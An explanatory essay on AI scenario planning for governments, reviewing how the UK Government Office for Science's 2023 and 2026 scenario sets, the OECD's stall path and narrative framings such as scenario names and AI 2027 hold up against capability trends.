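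The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. In between, by the office's figures, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete with 50% success doubled about seven and a half times, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

The changes to the ends of the axes show where the 2023 set went wrong. Its capability estimates were too low, since by 2026 AI agents had passed its lowest level for 2030, and its best case for cooperation was too optimistic.

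The access axis became outdated in a different way. It tied expensive models to big companies and cheap ones to thriving open developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China went on to lead in open-weight models. Yet the office still expected a few large companies to dominate the frontier. The 2023 grid had no cell for a world with features of both ends of the axis. The new edition can describe such a world more easily because it moved constraints such as scarce chips and data into the capability axis.

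The choice of uncertainties lasted much better. When the office reviewed them for 2026, it concluded that they still captured the main questions and kept them broadly the same, but it rewrote all the scenarios and the supporting evidence. This is decent evidence that the structure of a scenario set lasts longer than its details, although the same office made both judgements.

The 2026 set may already need another revision. At its lowest capability level for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". That limit is most likely to fail in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, so AI can try many arguments and discard the failures without waiting for an experiment or a person's judgement.

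The office partly allows for this, because its low-capability scenarios already have AI outperforming experts in "verifiable domains". But its definition of the lowest level makes no exception for these domains, so a single important proof that AI finds by itself would contradict it. The office could fix this by limiting the definition to breakthroughs that need experiments, fieldwork or human judgement.

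Evidence on the rest of the definition is mixed. At the lowest level, AI also struggles with longer, open-ended tasks, yet Claude Fable 5.2 has already spent eight days building a prototype operating system. AI at this level also isn't fully reliable, which still fits, because none of the six models Hong tested on real work met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

The OECD's Progress Stalls path became outdated faster, and was already obsolete as a description of 2030 when the OECD published it in February 2026. It projected that AI would manage four-hour coding tasks in 2030, but by the British figures, leading models could already manage 12-hour tasks in the month it was published.

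AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level. A ministry can therefore keep the plateau archetype and replace the OECD's numbers with those of late 2026. That changes the policies too, since a plateau in which AI can spend days building software is far more disruptive than one in which it writes four hours' worth of code.

### Loaded names and mixed futures

A scenario's name can influence people before they have read anything else. Few officials will read Decentralised Mayhem, one of the Centre for Future Generations' endings, with an open mind about open-weight models. *Distributed empowerment* has the opposite problem. It covers only worlds in which people gain power, by definition, but an official who sees the name beside a proposal for open models may assume that spreading AI automatically empowers people.

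Neutral labels such as "World B" would avoid this, but participants would soon forget which world was which. Testing for the effect is more practical. A planner can give two groups the same profile under different names and see whether they recommend the same policies.

Attractive names may also draw planners towards the futures they describe. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring on comfortable futures that seem probable, and argue that preparing for harder ones often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is true of technical staff and good monitoring but less true of restrictions, which may prevent a disaster in a dangerous world yet would still be a burden in a safe one.

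Another criticism is that archetypes are too neat for a messy world. In late 2026 a handful of companies owned most AI computing power, anyone could download models a few months behind the best, and the EU had postponed part of its AI law. Each of the three archetypes describes part of that situation. The usual reply is that a real situation can combine several archetypes, and the Government Office for Science likewise expects the future to include elements of each of its scenarios.

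That reply works only if planners also test mixtures of the types. In a world with a few dominant companies and many open models, a licensing scheme could protect those companies from new competitors and still fail to control the models people had already downloaded. A planner who tested licensing only in the pure types would see these two problems separately and might underestimate how bad the policy could be. Averaging the types would not help, because an average can describe a world that is unlikely to occur.

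### End states without paths

An archetype usually describes where the world ends up but not how it gets there. This matters because a government can act only along the way. Two worlds with the same profile in 2030 may also be heading in different directions. In its outlook to 2040, the Government Office for Science suggests that the slowdown in the Slow Burn scenario could give institutions more time to prepare, or could leave them unready for a sudden breakthrough.

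Adding a path helps, but it doesn't guarantee that planners will see the consequences that matter to them. Abdelwahed and colleagues used their scenario program to work out how disrupted shipping routes could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. Starting from January 2021, the program generated the blockage of the Suez Canal that March and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. It missed the halts in production that followed in January 2024, which a factory manager would have cared about most.

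Paths also bring back the conjunction problem, since every extra event makes the story less likely to come true as written. A reasonable compromise is to give each archetype two or three short paths with different causes. A policy that works on only one of these paths may not protect against the archetype in general.

### Stories that influence what they describe

Stories about AI can also change what governments do. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that they narrow the policies people consider. The researchers study "sociotechnical imaginaries", which are shared visions of the future that technology could bring. They compare one text from each of three groups:

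- **People worried about existential risk.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity and calls for strict international limits.
- **Accelerationists.** The investor Marc Andreessen treats technology as the source of progress and regulation as an obstacle.
- **Critics of present harms.** The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse it.

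Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such narratives treat the course of AI as settled, which leaves extreme policies such as central control or no regulation as the options. They prefer pragmatic regulation that doesn't depend on one vision of the future.

The concern is plausible, but the study compares what three documents say and doesn't show that any government considered fewer policies because of them. Its reading of the Distributed AI Research Institute also fits the argument poorly, because it finds that the institute does not see AI as inevitable and believes people can reshape or reject it. The study also cites an analysis of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, which found several competing visions of AI. EU lawmakers therefore heard a wide range of views, though they may not have given them equal weight.

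A set of contrasting archetypes should narrow debate less than a single manifesto does, but it can still do harm if all its scenarios share an assumption. If each scenario includes a race between the United States and China, for instance, officials may come to treat the race as a fact and fund their own side of it, which would make the race more likely. A set should include at least one scenario without the assumption most common in the others, even if the writers consider that scenario unlikely.

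Stories can also prevent what they describe. If governments read *AI 2027*, became alarmed and agreed to slow down, the story would have been useful because its race ending did not come true. This makes such stories hard to score, because their authors could claim credit for any predicted disaster that didn't happen. Authors can guard against this by stating in advance what they expect if governments do nothing and which actions would change their forecast. Readers could then check whether anyone took those actions before giving the story credit.
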